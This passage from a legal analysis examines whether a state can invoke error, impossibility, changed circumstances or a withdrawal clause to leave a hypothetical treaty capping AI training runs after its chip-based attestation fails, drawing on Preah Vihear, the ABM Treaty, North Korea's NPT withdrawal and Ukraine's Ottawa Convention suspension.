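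The treaty's own provisions can weaken the plea even more. Suppose the treaty requires the parties to meet within thirty days if attestation fails and gives inspectors extra visits in the meantime. This clause shows that the parties foresaw a failure, and it gives A a remedy other than leaving. Careful drafting therefore makes Article 62 somewhat harder to invoke. If the treaty does not mention possible failure, the plea remains available, but A has little else to rely on.

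Kulaga points out that a party must show a clear link between the lost circumstance and the treaty's purpose, but that the link must not be expressed in a way that made the change foreseeable. A preamble that calls reliable attestation indispensable would help A prove that it was an essential basis of consent. B would then argue that the parties included those words because they were worried about losing reliable attestation, and so the loss was foreseeable.

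A still has an argument if the failure is much larger than the one in the clause. Suppose the clause covers defects in a particular model of chip and gives the host state ninety days to replace the chips. Then a mathematical advance breaks every manufacturer's signature schemes, and nobody can supply a replacement for years. A can say that the parties foresaw a faulty product but not the loss of the whole method. The fairest test is probably whether the remedy in the clause still works. If extra inspections can restore adequate detection, A should lose, however surprising the mathematics. If they cannot, the clause shows only that the parties foresaw a smaller problem.

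### Whether the obligations have changed

The last condition is at least as hard for A to meet. The cap forbids A from training a model above a certain size, just as it did before the university's paper, and complying has become no harder or more expensive. A has only lost assurance about B and C.

The International Court of Justice dealt with this condition in 1973 in the Fisheries Jurisdiction case between Britain and Iceland. In a 1961 exchange of notes, Britain had accepted Iceland's twelve-mile fishing zone, and the two had agreed that either could take a dispute over any further extension to the Court. Iceland later announced a fifty-mile zone and denied that the Court could hear the case, citing changes in fishing techniques and its own vital interests. The Court held that a change must increase the burden of the remaining obligations so much that performance becomes something essentially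 different from what the party undertook. Iceland had undertaken to let the Court decide a certain kind of dispute. Changes in fishing techniques had not altered that undertaking, and the dispute before the Court was exactly the kind the two states had in mind.

B can likewise argue that A undertook to stay below the cap, and that staying below it is still the same act. A can reply that it never promised to restrain itself regardless of what others did. The bargain was restraint that each party could check in the others. If A can no longer check, it is restraining itself unilaterally and on trust, which is a different undertaking even though A's engineers do the same things every day.

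In English, the change must radically transform the "extent" of the obligations. Kirgis notes that the French text uses *portée*, which could also mean "impact". The French version of the Convention is as authentic as the English one, so A can fairly argue that the condition covers how an obligation affects the party bearing it as well as how many things it requires. The International Law Commission's reasons for the rule support this reading, since the Commission was concerned about treaties that come to place an "undue burden" on one party. Even on this reading, A still has to show that the impact has changed radically.

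The threshold for deterrence gives a rough way to measure this. Suppose State C would gain ten units from a secret run that nobody detects and lose one unit if caught. With attestation working, C's expected result from cheating for a year is

(0.06 × 10) − (0.94 × 1) = −0.34

and after the paper it is

(0.30 × 10) − (0.70 × 1) = 2.30

C used to have a reason to comply and now has a reason to cheat. A accepted the cap when its rival was also holding back, but must now obey it while that rival has an incentive to race ahead in secret. A could reasonably call that a radical change in the obligation's impact. If C's gain and loss are equal instead, its expected result from cheating moves from −0.88 to −0.40. C still expects to lose by cheating, so A's obligation has much the same impact as before.

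B's best answer to this comes from the Danube case, where the court did not treat a less profitable project as a radically different one. A treaty that gives A less assurance than it hoped for is arguably just a worse bargain. That answer is persuasive if the remaining layers of verification still deter cheating, but much weaker if every layer has failed, because A then has none of the checking it bargained for. No court has decided whether the loss of reciprocal assurance can transform an obligation whose wording and burden stay the same. A would probably lose under the language of the 1973 judgment unless its remaining verification was close to worthless.

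A could try to limit the damage by asking for release from the cap alone while keeping its right to inspect B and C. An old German case, Bremen v. Prussia, suggests this would fail. The court thought the doctrine did not apply when a party wanted to escape only certain restrictive clauses that had been an essential part of the exchange.

### A suspension that a court upheld

In the Racke case, decided in June 1998, the European Court of Justice let stand a suspension based on changed circumstances (summarised in Müllerson, *The ABM Treaty*, 2001). The European Economic Community's 1980 cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia had no end date, but either side could end it on six months' notice. When war broke out in Yugoslavia, the Community's Council suspended the agreement's trade concessions with immediate effect. The Court held that customary law on changed circumstances bound the Community,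 and that the Council had not made a manifest error in treating the fighting and its consequences for trade as a radical change.

Racke helps A in two ways. First, the agreement had an exit clause, so such a clause does not automatically rule out the doctrine, even though the International Law Commission had expected the doctrine to have little or no relevance to treaties that a party can end on notice. Second, the Court accepted a change in the circumstances surrounding the treaty. The customs concessions were unchanged, but war had destroyed the conditions for the cooperation they were meant to serve.

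The judgment is weaker support than it looks, though, because the Court was reviewing a decision by an institution of its own legal order and asked only whether that decision was manifestly wrong. An international tribunal judging between A and B would have no reason to be so deferential to A. The European Court upheld the Council's assessment without having to make the finding itself, so the judgment is consistent with Kolb's statement that no international tribunal has ever found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. A country breaking up in a civil war is also a much larger event than the loss of one verification layer.

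### Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban

In 2025, Ukraine relied on the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances to stop performing the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans antipersonnel mines. The convention allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Ukraine was at war with Russia, which is not a party and had laid mines across much of Ukraine.

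Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describe Ukraine's move from withdrawal to suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The President signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June. By the time parliament voted on 15 July, the government had switched to suspension, and 299 of the 334 members present supported it. The government explained that Ukraine still shared the treaty's aims and meant to comply again once the military threat had passed.

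The notice that the United Nations (2025) circulated to the other parties cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article. But the Ukrainian law describes the step as "guided by the provisions of Article 62", as Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports. The foreign ministry's statement, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), follows that article's condition that the parties did not foresee the change. It says that when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, the circumstances of Russia's invasion and mass use of mines "did not exist and could not have been foreseen". Ukraine also said that when it joined the ban, it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

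Several parties formally objected, including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia. In December 2025 the Meeting of the States Parties adopted a report which, as quoted in Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, concluded that "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations." The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) also called on Ukraine and Greece to present plans for destroying their stockpiled mines, which makes sense only if Ukraine was still bound.

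Ukraine did not change course. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines, including drone-delivered types. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) adds that some were 3D-printed. According to both, the campaign's annual monitoring report found the suspension unlawful. Five other parties (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) were at peace and could simply withdraw.

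Much of the case against Ukraine would not apply to State A. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic rely heavily on the Ottawa Convention's promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", its bar on wartime withdrawal, and its purpose of protecting civilians during conflict. They also cite Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which sets aside questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, and a leading commentary that reads Article 73 as excluding war from Article 62. A cap on training runs that loses its attestation in peacetime raises none of these problems. But the Ottawa Convention took "under any circumstances" word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and if negotiators copied the phrase into an AI treaty, State B could make the same argument against State A.

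The dispute about foresight does carry over, since A faces the same choice between Kolb's test and the broader one. So does the objection to suspending a treaty that allows withdrawal but does not mention suspension. Switzerland treated Ukraine's suspension as incompatible with both the Ottawa Convention and the Vienna Convention. Kolb thinks that a right to withdraw may include a lesser right to suspend, but only on the same terms. If the AI treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, A could not use the withdrawal clause to suspend the cap next week. To act faster, it would have to rely on Article 62, and even Article 62 does not let a state act at once without involving the other parties.

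The Meeting's conclusion is a weak precedent on Article 62 because it concerned what the Ottawa Convention allows, and Ukraine's argument from changed circumstances went unanswered, for what Kolb calls "obscure reasons". He thinks the plea is arguable, though quite uncertain. Nobody has tested it in court. Zavorotko and Plotnikov note that the only forum appears to be the parties' own meetings, which have no power to rule on violations. An AI treaty without a tribunal would leave A and B in the same position, each convinced of its own reading.

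### Vital interests

Ukraine's case fits a pattern that Kulaga described six years earlier. He argues that the doctrine is returning to use and that some governments are again tying it to what they consider their vital interests. Around 1900, influential jurists held that a state could abandon a treaty that threatened its self-preservation or vital development. The Vienna Convention's drafters later rejected the view that a state's own judgment of its vital interests could be enough to justify abandoning a treaty.

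Kulaga's examples vary in strength. Several are political arguments in legal language, and no international court has upheld any of them. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium, citing sanctions and NATO's military build-up as a fundamental change. In 2017 Denmark passed a law that would let it set aside European asylum rules in a crisis, and its government justified the law by the danger to a state's existence or welfare. Ecuador's constitutional court and parliament invoked a new constitution against an investment treaty, but the president used the treaty's own exit clause.

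Most of the claims that succeeded met little resistance. In 2001 Poland invoked its new constitution to end seven agreements on cultural and scientific cooperation, and only Cuba disputed its reasoning. The Philippines likewise accepted that its trade agreement with East Germany had ended because that country no longer existed. In such cases states agree to let old treaties end, which is easier when little is at stake.

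The 2023 suspensions of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, are not a precedent for a no-fault verification failure. NATO members announced them after Russia, the party for which the limits mattered most, had withdrawn from the treaty. Whatever legal ground best fits those suspensions, a no-fault verification failure is different because every party is still in the treaty and bound by it.

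Vital interests could affect A's case in two opposite ways, as Kulaga explains. A court could use them to set a stricter test, accepting only changes that endanger a state's existence or vital development, which the jurist James Brierly thought so rare as to be negligible. A might claim that a rival's secret lead in AI would be such a change, but it would need evidence that C was likely to seek that lead, and the loss of attestation is not evidence of that. Alternatively, A could claim the right to decide for itself whether its vital interests are in danger. The cap would then bind A only as long as A wanted, and B and C could claim the same freedom. States that want such a power usually write it into the treaty as a supreme-interests clause, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences.

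The International Law Commission expected few genuine cases of fundamental change, and it saw the doctrine mainly as a "lever to induce a spirit of compromise" in a party that refuses any change to an outdated treaty. A could use the plea this way without winning in court. If B is refusing extra inspections that the treaty does not require, a serious claim under Article 62 gives B a reason to accept them, because B cannot be certain that A would lose.

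## Original defects, lost equipment and excused non-performance

State A may do better with a ground that doesn't require a violation by another party or a change since signature. If the chips were forgeable from the start, A can argue that its consent was based on a mistake. If the equipment is gone, A can argue that nobody can perform the treaty any longer. If State B promised working attestation and its attestation failed, B would need an excuse from the law of state responsibility.

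### A mistake at signature

Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke an error to invalidate its consent to a treaty. The error must concern a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the parties concluded the treaty, and that assumption must have been an essential basis of its consent. This rule fits a latent flaw well, because A was wrong about the chance of detection from the day it signed.

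One condition in Article 48 is easier to meet than its counterpart in Article 62 because it concerns only the consent of the state that made the mistake, whereas Article 62 concerns the consent of all the parties. The International Law Commission meant Article 48 to cover an error by one party as well as an error shared by all. A can therefore rely on its own records to show why it ratified.

Under Article 48, A has to plead a mistake about the facts on the day of signature, such as a belief that nobody could forge these chips' statements. A mistaken prediction that the chips would stay secure for ten years does not qualify. Neither does a pure mistake of law, such as a belief that the treaty obliged B to replace defective chips. The Commission thought that allowing such pleas would make treaties dangerously unstable.

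There are few precedents. Almost all the cases the Commission found concerned geography, and most of those concerned maps.

### The map of Preah Vihear

The leading case concerns the temple of Preah Vihear, on the frontier between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, agreed with France, which ruled Cambodia, that the frontier in that area would follow the watershed. French officers drew the maps at Siam's request. One map, which reached Siam in 1908, showed the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put the temple in Thailand and that Siam had accepted the map by mistake.

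The International Court of Justice (1962) rejected the plea of error. It held that a state cannot rely on an error if its own conduct contributed to the error, if it could have avoided the error, or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error.

The facts were bad for Thailand. The map clearly showed the temple, with the frontier well to the north of it, so anyone checking that stretch would have seen the problem. Siam's interior minister thanked the French for the maps and asked for fifteen more copies of each. Thailand said that only minor officials with no training in map-making had seen them. The Court found this untrue, and added that a government that showed such maps only to minor officials did so at its own risk. Siam had left the work to French experts and accepted the result "without any independent investigation". Thailand's own surveyors found the discrepancy in 1934–35,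 but Thailand kept using the map and did not challenge it until 1958.

If A had let a company in B design the attestation, received the technical file and never tested the chips, it would be in much the same position as Siam. It could not excuse itself by saying it had no cryptographers. If A's laboratories had spent a year attacking the chips and found nothing, its plea would be far stronger.

Article 48 is slightly more favourable to A than the Court's wording. The International Law Commission left out the Court's words "or could have avoided it" because they gave the rule so little room to operate. A state can avoid almost any error with enough effort, and A could have hired the university's researchers before it signed. But the Commission said it was not questioning the Court's wording in the context of that case. If A is not a party to the Convention and has to rely on custom, B could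 argue that the customary rule still contains the wider exclusion.

### Do published warnings put everyone on notice?

B will say that any government that signed a treaty relying on commercial attestation was on notice because of the published attacks on that technology. Article 48 helps B because it requires notice only of a "possible" error.

It is harder to say how specific a warning has to be. At Preah Vihear, the warning was on the map that Siam accepted, at the exact place in dispute. A general remark that all security hardware fails eventually is a much weaker warning. If it counted as notice, no state could ever plead error about a technology, and the exclusion would again leave almost no cases where the rule applied. At the other extreme, an attack on the same chip published two years before signature would surely defeat the plea.

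Many real cases will fall between these, for example when researchers break an earlier model and the manufacturer says it has fixed the fault. A could argue that the fix addressed the warning. This is persuasive if A or an independent laboratory checked the fix, but not if A relied on the manufacturer's word, as Siam relied on the French officers.

Under Article 48, a State cannot plead error if the circumstances put "that State" on notice, so the plea may be open to some parties and not others. If A's intelligence service had privately broken the chip before signature, A could hardly plead error, although C might. A published attack on the treaty's own chip design probably puts every party on notice, because any government can read it. C could not avoid this by saying that its negotiators did not follow the technical journals.

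If the treaty relied on today's commercial attestation, the plea would be hard to sustain unless the flaw was of a new kind. Suppose every attack published before signature required physical access to the chip, and the university's attack works over a network. A knew that a host could tamper with its own machines and may have accepted the treaty because it expected inspectors to notice. But it could fairly argue that it had no warning of remote forgery.

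### Undoing consent from the beginning

If A succeeded, it would probably get more than it wanted. Article 69 of the Convention, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (now the FCDO), says that an invalid treaty is void and its provisions have no legal force. The International Law Commission explained that this applies from the date the treaty was concluded, not just from the date a party raises the error. If the treaty had three parties, only A's consent would be invalid, and B and C would remain bound to each other unless they pleaded the same error.

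The parties would then have to deal with years of conduct under a treaty that, for A, had never existed. Article 69 has two rules for this:

- Acts that a party performed in good faith before anyone invoked the error do not become unlawful merely because the treaty is void.
- Each party may require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without those acts.

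A could ask B to destroy the logs it had received, but B's inspectors could not forget the layout of A's data centres, and A could not recover the years in which it kept its training runs below the cap. A's argument would also undermine any claim against C for a training run above the cap in the second year, because it implies that C never owed A that restraint. If B had tricked A into signing, A could plead fraud instead, and B could not claim the protection of these two rules.

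Article 48 offers no temporary release, because an error can only invalidate consent, so it is poorly suited to a flaw that engineers can fix in two months. A also cannot wait to see whether the repair works while behaving as though the treaty were valid, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts can lose the plea by acquiescing, much as Thailand did with the map.

B could also rely on Article 44, under which a party may have to invoke a ground against particular clauses alone if the ground relates solely to them. This applies if the clauses are separable, if they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and if continuing with the rest of the treaty would not be unjust. B could argue that A was mistaken only about attestation, which B and C had never thought essential, so A could drop the attestation clause but would still have to obey the cap. A's best answer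 is that continuing with the cap without its main check would be unjust.

### Is attestation an object or a means?

Article 61, on impossibility, allows a party to terminate a treaty or withdraw from it if an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty permanently disappears or is destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. The article does not require A to have been mistaken about anything.

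The International Law Commission found few examples in practice. It had in mind an island sinking beneath the sea, a river drying up, and the destruction of a dam or hydroelectric installation. It preferred suspension and would allow termination only if the impossibility was clearly permanent. A leak of signing keys would not meet that test if the manufacturer could replace the affected chips within a year.

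A's larger difficulty is the word "object". The Commission's 1964 draft had a separate rule on broken diplomatic relations, which let a party suspend a treaty if the break removed "the means necessary for the application of the treaty". Some governments feared that states would use this as a pretext. The Commission dropped the rule in 1966, noting that its article on impossibility covered the loss of an "object", whereas diplomatic relations were a "means".

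B can argue that attestation is also a means, since the treaty is about limiting training runs and attestation is only one way of checking that the parties do so. The Commission also reasoned that losing embassies did not stop states from carrying out a treaty, because they could still communicate directly or through third states. B could argue that losing attestation does not stop the parties from carrying out this treaty either, while inspectors and power monitoring remain.

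A can point out that people build dams and power stations to serve a purpose, and the Commission still treated them as objects. If a treaty requires the parties to exchange signed statements from certain chips, that exchange needs those chips as much as an agreement on sharing electricity needs a power station. A can add that the diplomats who finalised the Convention partly reversed the Commission's decision. Article 63 makes an exception where diplomatic relations are "indispensable for the application of the treaty", so losing a means can sometimes matter. B will answer that the conference wrote this exception for diplomatic relations and left "object" unchanged in Article 61.

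Even if A wins that argument, its chips have not disappeared or been destroyed. They still sign statements, but nobody can trust those statements. Article 61 fits a sensor that burns out much better than one whose reports an outsider can forge.

A also has to show that performing the treaty is impossible, but it can still obey the cap. At most, the clause on exchanging reliable attestation has become impossible to perform, and Article 44 might confine A's plea to that clause. The conference refused to widen Article 61 to cover a state that could not make payments because of serious financial difficulties, so a tribunal is unlikely to extend it to a state that can perform but does not want to. Article 61 would fit if the three states had agreed to train large models only in one shared data centre and an earthquake had destroyed it.

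### Excuses for the host

Suppose B promised to "maintain functioning attestation" and could not. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) deliberately left out the grounds that might justify such a failure. The Commission dealt with them later in its 2001 Articles on state responsibility, which include two that B might use, force majeure and necessity.

Force majeure, under Article 23, requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. In one arbitration, Greece had requisitioned a French company's lighthouse, which enemy action then destroyed. The tribunal accepted force majeure and rejected a French claim for the lighthouse's restoration. B's case is less clear. According to the International Law Commission, an unforeseen event must be neither foreseen nor "of an easily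 foreseeable kind", so the published attacks that would weaken A's plea of error would also weaken B's plea. B could rely on an irresistible force instead, but it would have to show that it could not avoid or oppose the failure by its own means. Replacing every chip may be very expensive, but expense alone does not make performance materially impossible.

B would also have to prove its excuse, since it is often the only state that knows the relevant facts. It loses the excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct, but not if it contributed innocently. B should therefore keep the excuse if it chose in good faith a supplier that later proved unreliable. B also loses the excuse if it accepted the risk, and the Commission says that such acceptance must be unequivocal. A bare promise to maintain attestation probably does not meet that standard, but a promise to maintain it "whatever the cause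 of failure" would.

Necessity, under Article 25, covers a state that chooses not to perform because this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Suppose the flaw in the attestation system also lets intruders into B's military networks, and B switches the system off. B might have a good plea if it could not simply isolate the affected machines. A would struggle to plead necessity for a training run above the cap, because a suspicion that C might be cheating is not an imminent peril. The run might also seriously impair an essential interest of B or C, which Article 25 forbids.

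Both pleas excuse a particular failure but leave the treaty in force, as the court held against Hungary in the Danube case. Under Article 27 of the 2001 Articles, the excused state must comply again once the excuse ends. The article leaves open whether that state must compensate others for material loss. Neither plea releases A from its own obligations, and A cannot take countermeasures while B has a valid excuse, because countermeasures require a wrongful act by B.

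### Can an excused failure still be a material breach?

Lawyers can disagree about whether excused non-performance is a "violation" under Article 60. On one view, an excuse removes the wrongfulness of B's conduct, so there is no violation and no "defaulting State". On the other, B has still not done what it promised. Article 23 covers an act "not in conformity with an international obligation" and removes only its wrongfulness. Article 60 also rests on reciprocity, and A loses the benefit of B's promise whether or not B has an excuse. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention does not resolve the disagreement, because it leaves questions of state responsibility open.

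The first view fits the Convention better. Article 61 already deals with performance that becomes impossible through nobody's fault, and its conditions are narrow. If every excused failure counted as a breach, A could avoid those conditions by relying on Article 60. But the first view is awkward when the excuse lasts for years, because A must keep all its promises while B lawfully keeps only some. A might then fall back on the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, which Greece pleaded in the Interim Accord case. The International Law Commission describes this doctrine as a feature of certain mutual obligations, a description that would at least fit a cap each state accepts in exchange for the others' restraint.

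The table leaves out material breach, which requires a violation. Each failure belongs in two rows, one for when the defect arose and one for how long it will last.

| Failure | Ground for A | Main obstacle | Consequence if A succeeds | Possible excuse for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent flaw | Error (Article 48) | Published warnings, or A's failure to test the chips | A's consent is void from the start, and past acts in good faith remain lawful | Force majeure, if the flaw was not easily foreseeable |
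| Supervening break | Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | The parties may have foreseen a failure, and the cap is no harder to obey | Withdrawal, termination or suspension | Force majeure, if B could not prevent the break |
| Repairable fault | Temporary impossibility (Article 61) | Attestation may be only a means, and A can still obey the cap | Suspension until the repair | Force majeure, until B is able to make the repair |
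| Permanent loss | Permanent impossibility (Article 61), or Article 62 if the loss came after signature | The same obstacles, plus proof that no substitute will work | Withdrawal or termination | Force majeure for as long as performance is impossible, with the treaty still in force |

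## Withdrawal clauses for extraordinary events and supreme interests

The grounds discussed so far come from the general law of treaties, and State A would struggle to prove most of them. But arms control treaties usually contain their own withdrawal clause, which Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to use. The best-known is Article X(1) of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a treaty in which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons. Under Article X(1), a party may withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have endangered its "supreme interests".

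If the AI treaty copied this clause, A could leave after the university's paper without accusing B or C of anything. A would not have to show that nobody foresaw the failure, or that its obligations had become radically different.

### Where the formula comes from

The wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests comes from Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones. The American negotiators wanted to be able to withdraw if a state outside the treaty, above all China, tested a bomb. Such a test would not breach the treaty, so the clause had to allow withdrawal without a breach. The United States did not withdraw when China tested a bomb in October 1964.

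Later treaties kept the test for withdrawal almost word for word but varied the procedure. The table includes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet missile defences.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | All other parties | Not required |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Required |
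| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | The other party | Required |
| New START (2010) | Three months | The other party | Required |

David Sloss, a law professor who had dealt with North Korea's withdrawal while working for the American government, thought the difference in addressees mattered. In an exchange that followed Kirgis's article in 2001, he argued that withdrawal concerns all parties under the NPT but is a matter between two states under the ABM Treaty.

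Even "the other party" can be hard to identify. Edward Ifft, the last American commissioner on the ABM Treaty's joint commission, recalls in *The Demise of the ABM Treaty* (2019) that representatives of four former Soviet republics sat across the table from him after the Soviet Union broke up. Some officials in Washington thought only Russia belonged there, partly because a treaty with one other party would be easier to end than a treaty with four. When the United States withdrew, it gave notice in all four capitals.

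### What State A would have to decide

The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the withdrawing state, so A does not need B's agreement or a finding by a technical body.

To withdraw under the clause, State A must decide that there have been "extraordinary events". The publication of a working attack is an event, and so is a leak of the signing keys. The clause does not require a change since signature, as Article 62 does, or a mistake at signature, as Article 48 does, so State A need not work out whether the flaw existed at signature or arose later.

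State B's best objection is that security hardware often fails, so one more failure is not extraordinary. But an event can be both foreseeable and extraordinary, as a great earthquake in Tokyo would be. B's objection is stronger if the manufacturer has already repaired four similar flaws and can repair this one in two months, or if the treaty has a routine procedure for such failures and that procedure is working.

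The events must also be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. This plainly includes a failure of the treaty's own verification system, but not a quarrel over tariffs. It also includes some events that would not normally support a plea of changed circumstances. If a rival outside the treaty trained a model far above the cap, A could cite that model much as the United States might have cited China's bomb.

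The events must also "have jeopardized" A's supreme interests. Jeopardy means danger, not harm, so A doesn't have to show that State C has cheated. But the danger must already exist. A warning that someone might learn to forge the chips' statements within five years would not normally be enough.

Suppose again that C would gain twice as much from a successful secret run as it would lose if caught, so deterring it requires a probability of detection above about 0.67. A can say with some confidence that a fall to 0.55 endangers it. At 0.70, an honest government could decide either way, because the treaty still deters C on paper but a small error would erase the margin. If inspection catches a run with probability 0.3 rather than 0.4, detection is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, which is too low to deter C.

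A must also consider what C would do with a secret lead, because the clause covers only "supreme" interests. If the forbidden model would only help C's companies sell more software, few people would call A's lost commercial advantage a supreme interest. If the model could disable A's military networks, a fairly small chance of that might be enough to justify withdrawal. Parties can reduce the doubt by stating in advance what would count as a threat to their supreme interests, as the United States did in 1972 when it linked its own to further limits on offensive weapons.

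### Three months and a written reason

A remains bound by the cap during the notice period, which is uncomfortable when it suspects that C is not observing it. Suppose C starts a secret run on the day A gives notice, and detection is equally likely at any moment in the year. With annual detection at 0.70, the chance of catching the run within three months is

1 − 0.30^(1/4) ≈ 0.26

With attestation working, it would have been about 0.51. A six-month period like the ABM Treaty's would raise the weaker figure to about 0.45, but A would have to hold back for twice as long. The longer period would also give engineers more time to repair the fault. Both periods are long enough for a two-month repair but too short for a year-long replacement of chips.

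A must also state the events that it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests. This is easy if a university has already published the attack. But if A's own intelligence service discovered the flaw, a detailed statement would show readers how to forge the chips' reports. The NPT does not specify how much detail a state must give. A could probably say that the reports no longer prove anything without revealing the method, although B and C might then doubt that the flaw exists.

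### Can anyone review the decision?

Kirgis and three other lawyers disagreed about this in 2001, when the United States was preparing to leave the ABM Treaty. Kirgis thought the clause appeared to let each party decide for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal existed, and he noted that the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating that decision.

Sloss went further and argued that whether a country's supreme interests are in danger is a political question and not "justiciable", meaning that a court cannot decide it. Other states could demand the required explanation and apply pressure, but in his view they could not challenge the withdrawing state's right to judge its own interests.

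Sloss was replying to André de Hoogh of the University of Groningen, who had argued that other states can dispute a withdrawal even without a review procedure. De Hoogh argued that the International Court of Justice, if it had jurisdiction, could decide whether certain developments were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, because that is a question about the meaning and application of a treaty. Cédric van Assche of the Free University of Brussels agreed that a court could decide whether such events had occurred, which he considered an objective matter.

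The grammar favours Kirgis and Sloss, because "decides" governs everything after it, both the existence of the events and the danger they pose. Van Assche's reading would be more natural if the clause let a party withdraw when "extraordinary events have occurred and it decides" that they endanger it.

But a state's right to decide does not rule out all review. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on a treaty under which France could refuse to help with a criminal investigation in Djibouti if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court held that France had wide discretion but had to use it in good faith. It also found that France had violated a separate duty to give reasons. On that approach, a court could ask whether A honestly believed what it wrote in its notice, but would not recalculate the 0.70. A would struggle to show good faith if its own officials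 had written that the remaining verification was adequate and that the real aim was to train a larger model.

All this requires a court with jurisdiction, and arms control treaties rarely provide one. De Hoogh concedes that jurisdiction over the United States would be hard to find because it had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's authority. Müllerson, in *The ABM Treaty*, observes that arms control agreements between the superpowers "do not provide, and in principle could not provide" for impartial settlement by a third party, so he calls his own references to such a body hypothetical. If A, B and C want an impartial body to review a withdrawal, they will have to name it in the treaty.

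### North Korea gives notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993. It complained of joint American and South Korean military exercises and of a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, to inspect two suspect sites.

De Hoogh and Sloss drew different lessons from the response. Russia, Britain and the United States were the NPT's depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. De Hoogh pointed out that all three had questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. Sloss, who took part in the American deliberations, recalled that the depositaries had reminded North Korea of its duty to explain itself and had not denied its right to withdraw. These accounts are partly compatible, since a government can call a reason unconvincing without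 calling the withdrawal unlawful. But the depositaries evidently thought they could test North Korea's reasons against the wording of the clause, and B and C could test A's reasons in the same way.

The Security Council passed a non-binding resolution calling on North Korea to reconsider its notice of withdrawal. In June 1993 North Korea suspended the notice, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

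On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended what it called a moratorium on its earlier withdrawal and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, calls this the first withdrawal from a modern multilateral arms control agreement under such a clause, and adds that North Korea had already violated the treaty when it invoked the clause.

A state that changes its mind about withdrawing is better seen as having revoked its notice, which Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows at any time before the notice takes effect. It must then give a full three months' notice if it wants to leave later. The claim that it can suspend its notice with a day left and serve only that day ten years later is weak, because a state could then keep a one-day exit open indefinitely, and the other parties would lose the warning that the notice period is meant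 to give them.

Nobody enforced that view. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but adopted nothing. In October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the Council demanded in resolution 1718 that it retract its announcement of withdrawal. North Korea refused, and the NPT's parties have never formally settled whether it is still a party.

### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

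The American withdrawal is the better precedent for State A because the United States did not accuse Russia of a violation. It withdrew because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

American opponents of the treaty had tried the general law first. In *The ABM Treaty*, Müllerson quotes a lawyer who told a Senate committee in 1999 that the disappearance of the Soviet Union had made performance impossible. Müllerson thought this wrong on elementary points of law. In May 2001 President George W. Bush emphasised how much the world had changed since 1972, and Kirgis thought he was preparing to invoke the rules on changed circumstances. By August an American official, John Bolton, was citing the withdrawal clause instead. The choice is easy to understand, since the clause required only a decision, a statement and six months' notice.

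Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001, citing the attacks of 11 September and the danger that terrorists or hostile states might obtain missiles. Penney (2002) reports in *Is that Legal?* that Russian officials had already pointed out that the attackers used fairly simple means, which did little to justify spending billions of dollars on missile defences. The objection also bears on the withdrawal clause itself, because the hijacking of airliners is not obviously related to the subject of a missile defence treaty. The wider missile threat was related, but the government had worried about it for years, which made it hard to call an extraordinary event.

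Penney accepts that the six months' notice technically met the treaty's requirement, but she doubts that the appeal to national security made the withdrawal lawful under custom, American law and the treaty's own provisions. Ahlström is also unconvinced by the American and North Korean explanations, and says the duty to explain moderated neither government. But he does not think either state broke the principle that treaties bind, since each used a right the treaty gave it.

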